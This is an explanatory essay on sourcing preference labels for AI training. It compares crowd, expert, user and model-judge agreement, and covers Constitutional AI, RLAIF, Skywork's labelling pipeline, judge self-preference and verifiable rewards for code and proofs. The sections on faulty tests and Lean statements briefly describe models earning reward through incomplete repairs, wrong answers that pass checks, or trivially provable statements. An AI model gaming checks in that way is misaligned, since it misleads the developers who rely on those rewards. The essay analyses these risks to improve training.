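A crowd did well at recognising hate speech on TikTok. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), researchers recruited German speakers online, and pairs of them agreed only moderately (average kappa 0.47). But a domain expert who labelled 120 of the items without seeing the crowd's answers matched the crowd's majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. Individual mistakes seem to have been mostly random here, so majority voting removed them. A developer could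 accept the unanimous labels and pay an expert to review only the rest.

Agreement is lower on some other labelling tasks. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares crowd workers with human coders on texts from 14 research papers and finds an average agreement of only 0.199 on a similar scale.

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, examined a case where voting did not rescue the crowd. They took 200 conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. Three experts in communication and a number of crowd workers rated the replies on 21 questions, such as whether the supporter validated the person's emotions or gave unwanted advice. The median agreement between experts was 0.58. Between the experts and the crowd it was 0.33. (The paper's discussion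 gives 0.20, but 0.33 matches its results for the individual questions.)

Crowd workers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions, perhaps because they gave the supporter credit for meaning well. For example, one supporter told someone in difficulty that everybody wishes things were different. The experts called this dismissive because it treated a personal trouble as something that happens to everyone. One of four crowd workers agreed, while the others thought it validated the person's feelings, encouraged them to say more, or showed understanding. Neither averaging several crowd ratings nor giving another group of workers an hour of training raised agreement to the experts' level.

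However, some of the people who had asked for support also rated the replies. On six questions about how a reply made them feel, their ratings agreed more with the crowd's than with the experts' (median agreement of 0.33 versus 0.11). Kumar and colleagues warn that politeness may have inflated the ratings of both crowd workers and support-seekers, which would overstate how much they agreed. Even so, the person who asked for support is a better judge of whether a reply made them feel understood than an expert applying a theory of communication.

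Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, studied emotional support in replies by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to Reddit posts from people venting or seeking advice. They distinguished three things a reply can do: soothe the person, reframe the situation by offering another way to see it, or endorse the person's own view of what happened and who was to blame. Two clinically trained raters from a university counselling programme and 94 lay people marked these behaviours. The figures involving trained raters cover the 60 replies that both marked.

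| Behaviour | Agreement between the two trained raters | Agreement among lay raters | Lay average against trained average | Cases the lay majority caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 86% |
| Reframing | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 67% |
| Endorsing | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 60% |

(The lay column uses a different statistic from the others, so only large differences between the columns mean much. The last column counts only cases that both trained raters had marked.)

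Individual lay raters hardly agreed about endorsement. Yet the average of about three of them matched the trained raters' average about as well as the two trained raters matched each other. Averages are steadier than individual ratings, so this comparison makes the lay group look better than it was, but it suggests that much of their error was random. Lay raters also tended to miss endorsement more often than they marked it where there was none. The lay majority caught 18 of the 30 cases that both trained raters had marked, and agreed in 86% of the cases where both had marked it absent. With so few cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%.

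Chi and colleagues asked the model to answer some posts as a close friend and others as a therapist. Across nearly 9,000 replies, it endorsed more and reframed less as a friend, yet lay raters found the two kinds of reply about equally helpful. A reward model trained on such judgements would probably score the two kinds about equally, even if the friend replies made some disputes worse by agreeing more often. The study did not follow anyone afterwards, so whether this happens is unknown, and agreement can be the right response to a person who has been treated unfairly. The trained raters' disagreement about endorsement is a further reason for caution, and disagreement among experts is a problem in other fields too.

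Experts and general readers disagree most sharply about fiction. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 readers with graduate degrees in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers to compare short passages imitating famous authors. Each blind comparison was between a passage by a person with the same kind of degree and one by a language model. When the models worked only from a prompt, the trained readers preferred the human writing by odds of nearly eight to one, while general readers preferred the AI's by 1.8 to one. Agreement was also higher among the trained readers, at 0.41 compared with 0.08 among general readers.

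So two groups looking at the same pairs would have trained a model in opposite directions. The trained readers had also written the human passages, though none judged their own, and their courses may have given them a shared taste. But after the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on an author's complete works, which removed many of its clichés, both groups preferred the AI's writing on average.

*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) finds a similar pattern in earlier research. In two of the studies it reviews, average readers favoured AI writing over human writing, and in two others literary experts favoured the human writing. It attributes part of the conflict to readers valuing different features. One group, made up largely of lay readers, cared about accessibility and a rich vocabulary. If a developer wants its model to write stories for those readers, it would be odd to call their preferences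 mistaken.

### Evidence about facts and authority over values

Coyne distinguishes annotators who supply evidence from annotators who have authority as representatives of the public, which helps decide whose judgement should count. Someone with better information can overrule a pharmacist who supplies evidence about a dose, but can't cancel the vote of a panel member who represents the public. Coyne would give the public a say in whether an assistant should name the winner of a disputed election or decline to answer, even though who won is a matter of fact.

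Some factual questions are about a community's attitudes, such as whether people would be offended if an assistant repeated a swear word from a popular song. A few people may be unusually good at sensing those attitudes, but the usual way to find out is still to ask a representative sample, whose members need no qualifications.

The annotators' role also determines how a developer should check the labels. If annotators are judging a fact, a dissenting label is probably an error, and a majority vote makes sense. If they are reporting a community's attitudes, their disagreement is part of the result. When 60% of a representative group finds an answer offensive, labeling it simply "offensive" discards the views of the other 40%. HelpSteer3-Preference filtered out pairs that caused wide disagreement, partly on the assumption that they were too subjective. That is reasonable for science questions,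 but in a dataset about public values it would remove the most contested cases.

One objection to the idea that annotators have authority is that they answer to the developer, who writes their instructions, pays them and can ignore the result. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies and keep their distance from them, and that a developer could do the same. This is possible, but besides recruiting a representative panel, the developer would have to commit to accepting decisions it dislikes.

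Coyne mainly recommends that developers stop asking for one overall preference. They could instead collect separate judgements of accuracy, offensiveness and style, each from suitable people. That would cost more, and someone would still have to decide how much each judgement counts towards the final reward. But each annotator who gives an overall preference also weighs these qualities, and nobody sees how.

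### When the annotator has no view to report

All of this assumes that annotators have opinions about what they are judging. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that they often don't. In two public datasets, they compared ratings from people who had rated the same or nearly the same item more than once on a 100-point scale. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of such pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is.

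One annotator rated the same routine reply to a greeting on three occasions, giving it scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, but gave zero to a reworded request for much the same thing.

The researchers classified 44 PRISM cases with exactly identical items. In 25 of them, including the greeting, they thought there was nothing in the text to have a preference about. In another 14, the annotator seemed to have formed a preference on the spot. A neutral reply about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 one time and 54 another, possibly because it looked balanced in one rating and evasive in the other.

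In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated requests about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half. More labels would mostly correct random inconsistency, as in the Bradley–Terry example, but not a skew in one direction. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the prompts.

That does not prove the new verdicts were better. People who rate almost everything near 100 have little room to be inconsistent, which could explain some of the link between consistency and severity. Ghafouri and colleagues studied only ratings, so they also leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model. They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one of two answers is clearly better. The problem is likely to be worst for close calls about values.

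It isn't clear that hiring experts would help. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation in consistency, so a developer could not have used them to screen out unreliable annotators. Specialists might be more consistent on questions within their subject, but some items, such as greetings, have no specialists. A cheaper precaution is to give people some of the same items twice. Someone who scores the same greeting both 10 and 100 probably has no real opinion of it, whereas two people who disagree about values may both be reporting real opinions. This check works for both facts and values, but it can't catch people who make the same mistake each time.

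### Where expertise is the wrong qualification

Expertise is the wrong qualification for judging someone else's reaction, a community's standard, or a choice that belongs to the public or the developer. A panel of specialists can do worse than a crowd here, because specialists may agree with each other but differ from everyone whose view matters.

| What the comparison asks | Whom to ask | How to check the labels |
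|---|---|---|
| Is this drug dose correct? | People who know the subject | Known answers and agreement |
| Does this reply endorse the user's version of events? | Raters trained to recognise it | Agreement between trained raters |
| Did this reply make the user feel understood? | The user, or people in a similar position | Repeated questions |
| Would people find this offensive? | A representative sample of the community | Repeated questions, with disagreement kept |
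| Should the assistant take a side in a political dispute? | A representative panel whose decision binds the developer | Repeated questions, with disagreement kept |
| Should the tone be formal or friendly? | People who follow the developer's wishes | Comparison with the developer's own choices |

When a pair of answers raises several of these questions, a single overall preference mixes them. After years of reading medical prose, a paediatrician comparing two answers about a child's fever may misjudge which one a frightened parent would find easier to follow. A reward model trained on the paediatrician's preferences would learn their taste in prose as well as their medical knowledge.

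## Can a model's judgements replace human labels?

For everyday requests, comparisons made by a language model can train an assistant about as well as comparisons from ordinary annotators, at a small fraction of the cost. Specialists are harder to replace. Models' judgements match theirs closely on some criteria and poorly on others, and finding out which requires specialists' labels. Experiments at Skywork also suggest that a fairly small number of careful human labels can make a model's own labels much more useful.

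### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced reinforcement learning from AI feedback in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted to train Anthropic's assistant to be harmless without asking people which answers were harmful. They started with a version trained on human comparisons to be helpful, which would usually help with harmful requests too.

In the first stage, the researchers gave this model prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. The model answered, criticised its answer against a written principle, and rewrote it. For the wifi request, it first recommended an app, then criticised this as an invasion of privacy and rewrote the answer to advise against the idea. Each prompt went through four rounds of critique and rewriting, each with a randomly drawn principle. The team then fine-tuned a pretrained model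 on the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful answers so that it stayed useful.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. Another model received these as options A and B, along with a principle for choosing between them, such as picking what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The label was the probability this model gave to each letter, for example 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. Using these probabilities worked much better than recording only the preferred answer. The rest was ordinary RLHF, with a reward model trained on these labels and on human comparisons for helpfulness.

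| Material | From people | From models |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | 16 for each stage | None |
| Prompts meant to provoke harm | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Comparisons for helpfulness | 135,296 | None |
| Comparisons for harmlessness | None | 182,831 |
| Comparisons to test the models | 18,409 | None |

The model replaced one kind of human label, but people still wrote the principles, a few worked examples of each step and many of the prompts, and they made every judgement about helpfulness.

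In the final tests, crowd workers found the new assistant more harmless than one trained on human harmlessness labels, and about as helpful. But the human labels were at a disadvantage because they followed a definition of a good answer that the researchers had since dropped. Anthropic had collected them under instructions that simply asked for the more harmless answer, which rewarded replies like "I can't answer that". For the final tests, Bai and colleagues told workers to prefer answers in which the assistant explained its objection. Because of this change, the experiment doesn't show that the model was a better judge of harm than the crowd. It does show how easily a developer can change its criteria when a model does the labelling, since it only has to edit a principle and run the model again.

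With too much training, the assistant also began adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its replies. Rewriting the principles seemed to help, but the researchers first had to read the replies to notice the problem.

### AI and human feedback on the same tasks

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google made the missing direct comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). They took public datasets in which people had compared pairs of responses for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies and giving harmless ones. They had a large PaLM 2 model label the same pairs, then trained one reward model on the human labels and another on PaLM 2's. They gave PaLM 2 each pair in both orders because judge models can favour an answer for its position. People then judged the resulting assistants.

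| Test | AI feedback | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to those of the fine-tuned starting model | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful replies preferred to those of the starting model | 63% | 64% |
| Replies judged harmless | 88% | 76% |

The differences in the first two rows are within the range of chance, and head-to-head comparisons came out even, but the difference in harmlessness is larger than chance would likely produce. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Combining AI and human labels did no better than using human labels alone.

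The labelling model agreed with the human choice on 78% of summary pairs, while two people agree on 73–77%. The model's figure is slightly inflated because the researchers tested it only on pairs where the annotator had been confident. Its best agreement was about 69% on helpfulness and 72% on harmlessness. The assistants trained on its labels were still as good as those trained on human labels, as one would expect if many of the disagreements were random mistakes or involved responses of nearly equal quality.

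The human labels in this experiment came from ordinary annotators judging everyday text, so the result is weak evidence about specialists. Lee and colleagues urged extreme caution in medicine, law and employment, where they thought trained human experts should remain the gold standard. Developers have nonetheless extended AI feedback well beyond its first use. Lambert describes how they now also use the same judge models to test finished assistants and grade answers against rubrics.

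### Skywork's gold and silver labels

Most current systems combine human labels with model judgements. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed public account of such a mixture. The team gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, nearly all of which contained text written by models. The labels were so unreliable that training a reward model on another 12 million of these pairs, unchecked, barely improved it.

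In the first stage of the clean-up, language models wrote notes on each pair, covering the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and what a good answer should contain, plus a guideline for judging that pair. Human annotators corrected the notes and chose the better answer, producing what the team called gold labels. Models labelled a larger set, called silver, which the team used to train a reward model.

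The gold labels then served as a test. For each gold pair, let p be the probability the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. The system fetched k similar pairs from the unchecked pool, where

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and k = 8(1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

The system therefore added eight similar pairs for each wrong prediction by the reward model, and one for each correct prediction made with 90% confidence. This focused the labelling on the kinds of pairs that the reward model got wrong or predicted with low confidence. To label each new pair, the system retrieved the most similar gold pairs and put them in the judge models' prompt as worked examples. Several models then voted on the label. The team repeated the cycle eight times and accumulated about a million pairs.

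The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs and used no human labelling. The team trained another reward model on gold labels alone. The team kept a public pair if its original label agreed with this gold model and with either the best reward model from the first stage or the panel of judge models. This left 26 million pairs in all. People who checked a sample agreed with 86% of the labels the filter had kept and 92% of those it had reversed. Filtering with two of Skywork's older reward models gave only 71% and 60%.

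The best reward model trained on the 26 million pairs had 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8.

### What the human labels added

Liu and colleagues tested parts of this recipe separately, using only the first of the eight cycles. One experiment varied who or what selected the training pairs, and another varied the help annotators received.

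| Experiment | Method | Gain in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Who selected the pairs | Models alone | 0.1 |
| | Models with human examples in the prompt | 0.9 more than models alone |
| | People | 2.3 |
| What annotators had | Only the conversation and the two answers | 0.4 |
| | The written notes and guideline as well | 1.1 |
| | Search engines and language models as well | 3.2 |

A gain of 0.1 is too small to distinguish from chance. Selection without human guidance did somewhat better over all eight cycles, bringing the reward model's score to 74.2, compared with 72.2 for unchecked data and 79.0 for the human-guided recipe. Reversing the labels marked as wrong raised the human-guided score to 83.0 but hardly changed the score without human guidance.

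The annotators in this comparison could consult most of the leading language models of the time, as long as they made the final decision themselves. They also had to check facts with a search engine, while some of the judge models had no web access. Part of the human advantage may therefore have come from search, which a developer could also give to a judge model.

The second experiment helps to separate skill from working conditions, because the same annotators worked under all three conditions. They labelled a different batch of pairs each time, and the batches differed by up to 0.6 points in how well they trained a reward model. People who saw only the two answers may therefore have added nothing, but the gain of 3.2 points is too large for batch differences to explain.

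Fewer than 20 trained annotators, some of whom also wrote the paper, did all this work over about nine months. They produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. Each label took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost $0.10 to $0.70. That comes to roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels for under $100,000. NVIDIA's far larger team had worked on HelpSteer3-Preference without language models.

The experiment shows that the same person can produce far more useful labels with guidance and a way to look things up, so a developer should probably provide these before paying for higher qualifications. But because it changed the tools and kept the people the same, it can't show what credentials add or whether tools matter more.

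The choice of material also favoured generalists, because annotators prioritised pairs with objective, uncontroversial answers and discarded pairs they couldn't decide. Liu and colleagues mention that some pairs required domain expertise, and that models with tools were the only practical way to label these without paying for experts.

### Do stronger judges change the result?

Liu and colleagues did not have the resources to run the newest reasoning models on millions of pairs, and they left open whether such models could label the pairs without human help. One of their checks suggests that better judges would narrow the gap. When they combined all the models used in the project, including the stronger ones added near the end, the panel averaged 86.0 on the seven benchmarks, about the same as the trained reward model. The panel did better on JudgeBench's correctness questions (87.8 against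 80.0) and slightly worse on a benchmark of people's actual preferences (75.7 against 77.3). The gain of 0.1 may therefore reflect the limits of early 2025 judge models as much as the limits of model labels in general.

Several 2026 studies address this question, though none repeats the experiment with a stronger judge. *LLMAdBench* (2026) supports using human labels for one narrow task, deciding where to place an advertisement in an assistant's answer. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was the weakest judge tested until the researchers trained it on human comparisons. It then did significantly better than much larger models that were only prompted. It seems that a small model can learn from examples how people react to advertising, which large models can't reliably guess.

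*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) extends a small set of human labels using a classifier that reads a model's internal activity. It compares the extended set with 50,000 original labels, about a hundred times as many as in the small set. In a small human evaluation, the extended labels did better than the original ones with one training method and worse with another that is more sensitive to labelling mistakes.

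A high benchmark score, which is all that Skywork's two experiments measured, doesn't guarantee that a reward model's labels will train a good assistant. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which generates preference data automatically, tried using Skywork's reward model to label its data. The model scored higher on a standard benchmark than the competing judge models, but assistants trained on its labels got significantly worse, so *ActiveUltraFeedback* switched to a large Qwen judge. Skywork had good results using the same model as a reward in reinforcement learning, so a reward model can evidently suit one use and fail at another.

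### How closely judge models match experts

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 200 items from each of five datasets in finance, law and biomedicine. The models received the same written guidelines as the experts and were scored on how often they chose the experts' agreed label. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the best average when answering directly, at 68.7%, but its scores ranged from 86.5% on one legal dataset to 47.0% on the other. Asking models to reason step by step lowered their average scores slightly, and models built for reasoning were seldom significantly better. Letting three models discuss their answers helped, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its answer, even when it was wrong.

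These scores lack a human baseline for comparison. Experts set the reference labels by consensus, and a single expert working alone would also miss some of them. The models are also old now. The unevenness of the results will probably hold up better than the averages, because later studies find it too.

In *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six physicians rated 300 answers to patients' questions. A GPT-4o judge agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other on whether an answer was correct and relevant. Agreement on whether an answer explained the risks was low even among the physicians, perhaps because they had to notice what it had left out.

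Physicians rated nearly all the models' answers as correct, so a judge that approved everything would also have agreed with them on correctness most of the time. The overall agreement figure therefore can't show whether the judge notices the few wrong answers, which is a harder test. Bologna and colleagues recommend using the judge to supplement physicians when there are too few of them, not to replace them.

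Two reviews show that a model's agreement with human experts depends heavily on the task and on how agreement is counted. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured tasks such as extracting information from records, but 0.47 to 0.71 for diagnosis and safety. Physicians agreed with each other at only 0.57 to 0.73 on the harder tasks, so a model could hardly have done much better. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) finds a median agreement of 0.83 across 13 studies. In one of those studies, the model scored 0.83 when it had to match at least one expert, but 0.51 when it had to match the majority.

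Newer models still don't reliably reproduce expert rankings. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) had three frontier models repeat comparisons that clinical specialists had made. The models generally picked the same best system as the specialists but ranked the others differently. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.47, Claude Opus 4.8 0.27 and GPT-5.5 −0.20. Combining the three models' judgements gave −0.07, which was lower than Gemini's or Claude's score alone.

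A model judge can be lenient on one set of cases and harsh on another, so a developer can't correct it by making it uniformly stricter or more lenient. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), GPT-5 was the most generous of three judges on one set of diagnostic cases, but on another it scored answers 15 points lower than physicians did. No general-purpose model matched the physicians' level of agreement on all five tasks in the study. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends that developers check a judge against physicians separately for each criterion, since a judge that recognises a complete answer may still misjudge whether a treatment is safe.

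### Near-experts and deep experts

A model judge may agree with experts less often on the subjects they know best. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) studied AI systems that write long reports on computer science questions. Their annotators, most of them with doctorates, first compared reports on existing questions within or near their own fields. They later wrote new questions on subjects they knew intimately, usually from their own research, and compared reports on those. The model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with 65.0% of their overall preferences on the existing questions and 57.3% on the questions they wrote themselves.

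Hwang and colleagues conclude that the model judge can replace a near-expert but not someone with deep knowledge of the question. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin, with only 60 comparisons in one setting and 75 in the other, few enough that chance could produce a gap in agreement of this size. The settings also differed in their questions and in one of the systems that wrote the reports. When identifying irrelevant paragraphs, the judge agreed more with the deep experts than with the near-experts.

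In a follow-up exercise, the annotators reviewed cases where they had disagreed with the model judge about relevance, this time with its reasons in front of them. Near-experts switched to the judge's answer more often than deep experts, who were more inclined to treat the difference as a matter of opinion. A near-expert who checks a model's verdicts may therefore approve some mistakes because the explanation sounds reasonable.

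Experts also disagreed with each other. On randomly assigned questions, two experts gave the same verdict 55.0% of the time, counting ties as a separate verdict, while the model judge agreed with experts 51.6% of the time. With newer models as the judge, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreement with experts stayed between 51% and 58%. When experts weigh qualities differently, there is no single expert opinion for a stronger judge to match.

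### A judge's preference for its own answers

Judge models may favour their own answers, a tendency known as self-preference. This matters in training because developers often use the same model, or closely related ones, to write and judge answers.

Measuring self-preference is difficult because a model may prefer its own answers out of bias or because they are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises earlier measurements for mixing the two explanations. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) addresses this by having eight models rank all eight models' answers to medical questions. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models did. All eight models favoured their own answers, including the two whose answers ranked last, so better answers can't explain the pattern.

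Two other studies from 2026 found no such effect. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models judge selections instead of written text, which removed style as a clue. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know whose selection they were scoring. It came back when the selection was labelled as their own, whether or not the label was correct. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, whose judges scored answers against a rubric, also found no systematic self-preference.

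These results would make sense if judges respond mainly to familiar style and detailed criteria leave less room for style to matter. No study has tested that explanation directly, but it suggests two easy precautions: hiding each answer's author from the judge and grading against specific criteria. Switching to a different model from the same family may not remove the bias. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tests judges that handle both images and text, finds that models built on Qwen tend to favour each other's answers.

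Human experts have such biases too. In the study by Bologna and colleagues, physicians wrote shorter answers than the models did. Physicians who rated whole answers gave the physician-written ones 0.78 for correctness, but those who rated one sentence at a time gave them 0.99. Longer answers apparently looked more correct when rated whole.

### Mistakes that the judge and the trained model share

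A judge can also reward a mistake that it would make itself. Suppose the judge and the model in training both learned an outdated drug dose from the same web pages. The model gives the old dose and the judge marks it correct, so training makes the mistake more likely. More labels from the same judge would repeat the error, just as more labels from annotators who all like long answers would repeat that preference.

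Adding other judge models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) used one open model to label 2,400 answers and built preference pairs from them. When three other models relabelled the answers, 91.7% of the pairs kept the same winner and only 1.2% reversed. The labels therefore did not depend much on the choice of model, but a lawyer might still disagree with them, because the four models may have learned the same misconceptions from similar text.

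Finding a mistake that models share takes information from outside the models, such as a known answer, a reliable reference work or a label from someone who knows the subject. If a model judge agrees with specialists 80% of the time, just 400 specialist labels are enough to measure that rate to within about four percentage points. But a random sample of 400 would contain only about four examples of a mistake that affects 1% of answers. To find a rare and dangerous mistake, specialists have to choose cases where they suspect the model will go wrong.

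## Why are medicine, law and finance said to need experts when mathematics and code do not?

In mathematics and programming, people can define a correct answer once and let a computer check every attempt a model makes. A computer can rarely check a diagnosis, a contract or a company valuation this way, so companies that sell expert data argue that specialists have to supply or judge the training material. Some of these judgements do take a specialist, but published sources already contain much of what a model needs to know, and a careful generalist or another model can check many answers against those sources.

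### One coding task and one mathematics task

SWE-bench, a collection of real repairs to 12 open-source Python projects, shows how code can be checked automatically. One of its tasks, which appears in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), concerns Django, a toolkit for building websites. Django's rule for usernames accidentally allowed names ending in an invisible line break.

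The model receives the bug report and the project's code from before the repair, and edits the code without seeing the tests. A program then runs two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and should pass if the model has fixed the bug. For this task, such a test could check that Django rejects a username ending in a line break. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass after the edit, which confirms that the repair broke nothing else. SWE-bench is a benchmark, but a developer can use the same procedure in training, giving a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

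A mathematics task can be simpler still. Suppose the question is how many whole numbers divide 360 exactly, and the reference answer is 24. The model writes out its working and puts the result in an agreed place, where a program compares it with 24. If four of 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25. Under the group formula used for DeepSeek-R1, each correct attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the correct ones more likely. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Someone therefore has to choose problems of suitable difficulty as well as supply the answers. The program checks only the final result, so an attempt that reaches 24 through faulty working still gets full reward.

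*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds formal logic, games and facts in a database to the areas where a program can compute the reward. It describes one way such a reward can fail, in which a model finds an incorrect answer that passes the check.

### Faulty tests

Writing a good test takes more expertise than running one. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and kept 500. It later had at least six engineers re-examine each of 138 of those 500 that its o3 model had not solved consistently. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. Some tests required details that the task never mentioned. One, for example, passed a fix only if it included a function called "get_annotation". Others checked for features that the description had left out.

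Because OpenAI chose problems that its model often failed, the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. Still, 82 faulty problems out of 500 is a lot after three experts had approved each one.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew the recommendation after a further audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, in which it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Models must have passed some of the broken tasks to score 80.3%. Engineers judged that 9.4% of all tasks had tests weak enough to pass an incomplete repair, while a review led by AI agents found only 4.1%. In training, such tests would reward models for incomplete repairs.

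Tests also miss qualities that matter to the people who maintain the code. According to AfterQuery's *Expert Data as the Bottleneck in AI Training*, the research organisation METR showed AI-written repairs that had passed SWE-bench's tests to project maintainers, who would have rejected roughly half. They objected to poor style, fragile assumptions and choices that didn't suit the rest of the project. AfterQuery sells expert data and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the conclusion fits the earlier evidence that programmers look for more than working code.

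### Proofs checked by computer

A proof assistant checks mathematics much more strictly than comparing final answers does. In Lean, the most widely used, mathematicians write a theorem and its proof as code, and a small program verifies every step. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean.

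The communities around Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, and several separate programs checked the logic. To check that the statement in Mathlib really was the Riemann hypothesis, the communities relied on specialists in Lean and number theory who had already vetted it. People could therefore know that the proof was correct without reading its 17 million lines, as long as someone understood the few that stated the theorem.

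That reading is easy to get wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake makes the statement impossible to prove. A mistake that made the statement too easy could let a model earn full reward for proving something worthless.

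Checking a statement takes longer when its definitions are new. The company Axiom has a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions carefully.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model, many with Lean code, and announced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. By Xena's count, the code for about 38 of the 290 formalised results did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only the words "checked in Lean" could have assumed so.

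*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), written by seven specialists in formal proof, describes AI as "remarkably good at proving theorems", both in Lean and in ordinary prose. Experts still matter, but they mostly work on the statement of a problem, which needs doing only once, and the computer checks every attempt at solving it.

### The argument for experts

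Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce training data and tests for AI companies, states the general case in a slogan: the bottleneck "isn't compute, it's human expertise". The argument behind it has four premises.

1. Public text leaves out much of what professionals know. AfterQuery points out that the web preserves finished work and discards the process behind it, so that a medical chart gives the diagnosis but not the alternatives the doctor ruled out. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, adds that no model inherently knows how a particular company does a task. Foody is Mercor's chief executive, and the essay announced an investment that valued the company at $20 billion.
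2. Professional work has no cheap automatic check. A feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), contrasts code, which a computer can run, with a financial analysis, which has no objective test of quality. AI companies have therefore paid professionals billions of dollars to write standards.
3. A lay judge can't distinguish a good answer from a plausible one. AfterQuery makes this its main reason for using experts, and thinks that on the hardest tasks a grader must be able to do the work personally.
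4. Mistakes are costly, because they can harm a patient or lose a client's case. This is presumably one reason why Lee and colleagues wanted trained experts to remain the standard in medicine and law.

These premises support hiring experts for different work. A model's lack of know-how is a reason to have experts write demonstrations. The lack of an automatic check and the limits of lay judges are reasons to have experts grade answers or write criteria. High costs affect how much a developer should spend on either kind of work.

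Some proponents of expert data say that code needs experts too. Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, recommends physicians for medical AI, lawyers for legal AI and analysts for financial AI, but also senior engineers to review a model's software design decisions. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising that rate for attorneys, which suggests there is demand for lawyers at least. None of these proponents compares experts' data with data from generalists who have good reference material.

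### What public text leaves out

A lot of professional reasoning is public. Judges publish the reasons for their decisions, medical case reports discuss the diagnoses a doctor rejected, and finance textbooks work through valuations line by line.

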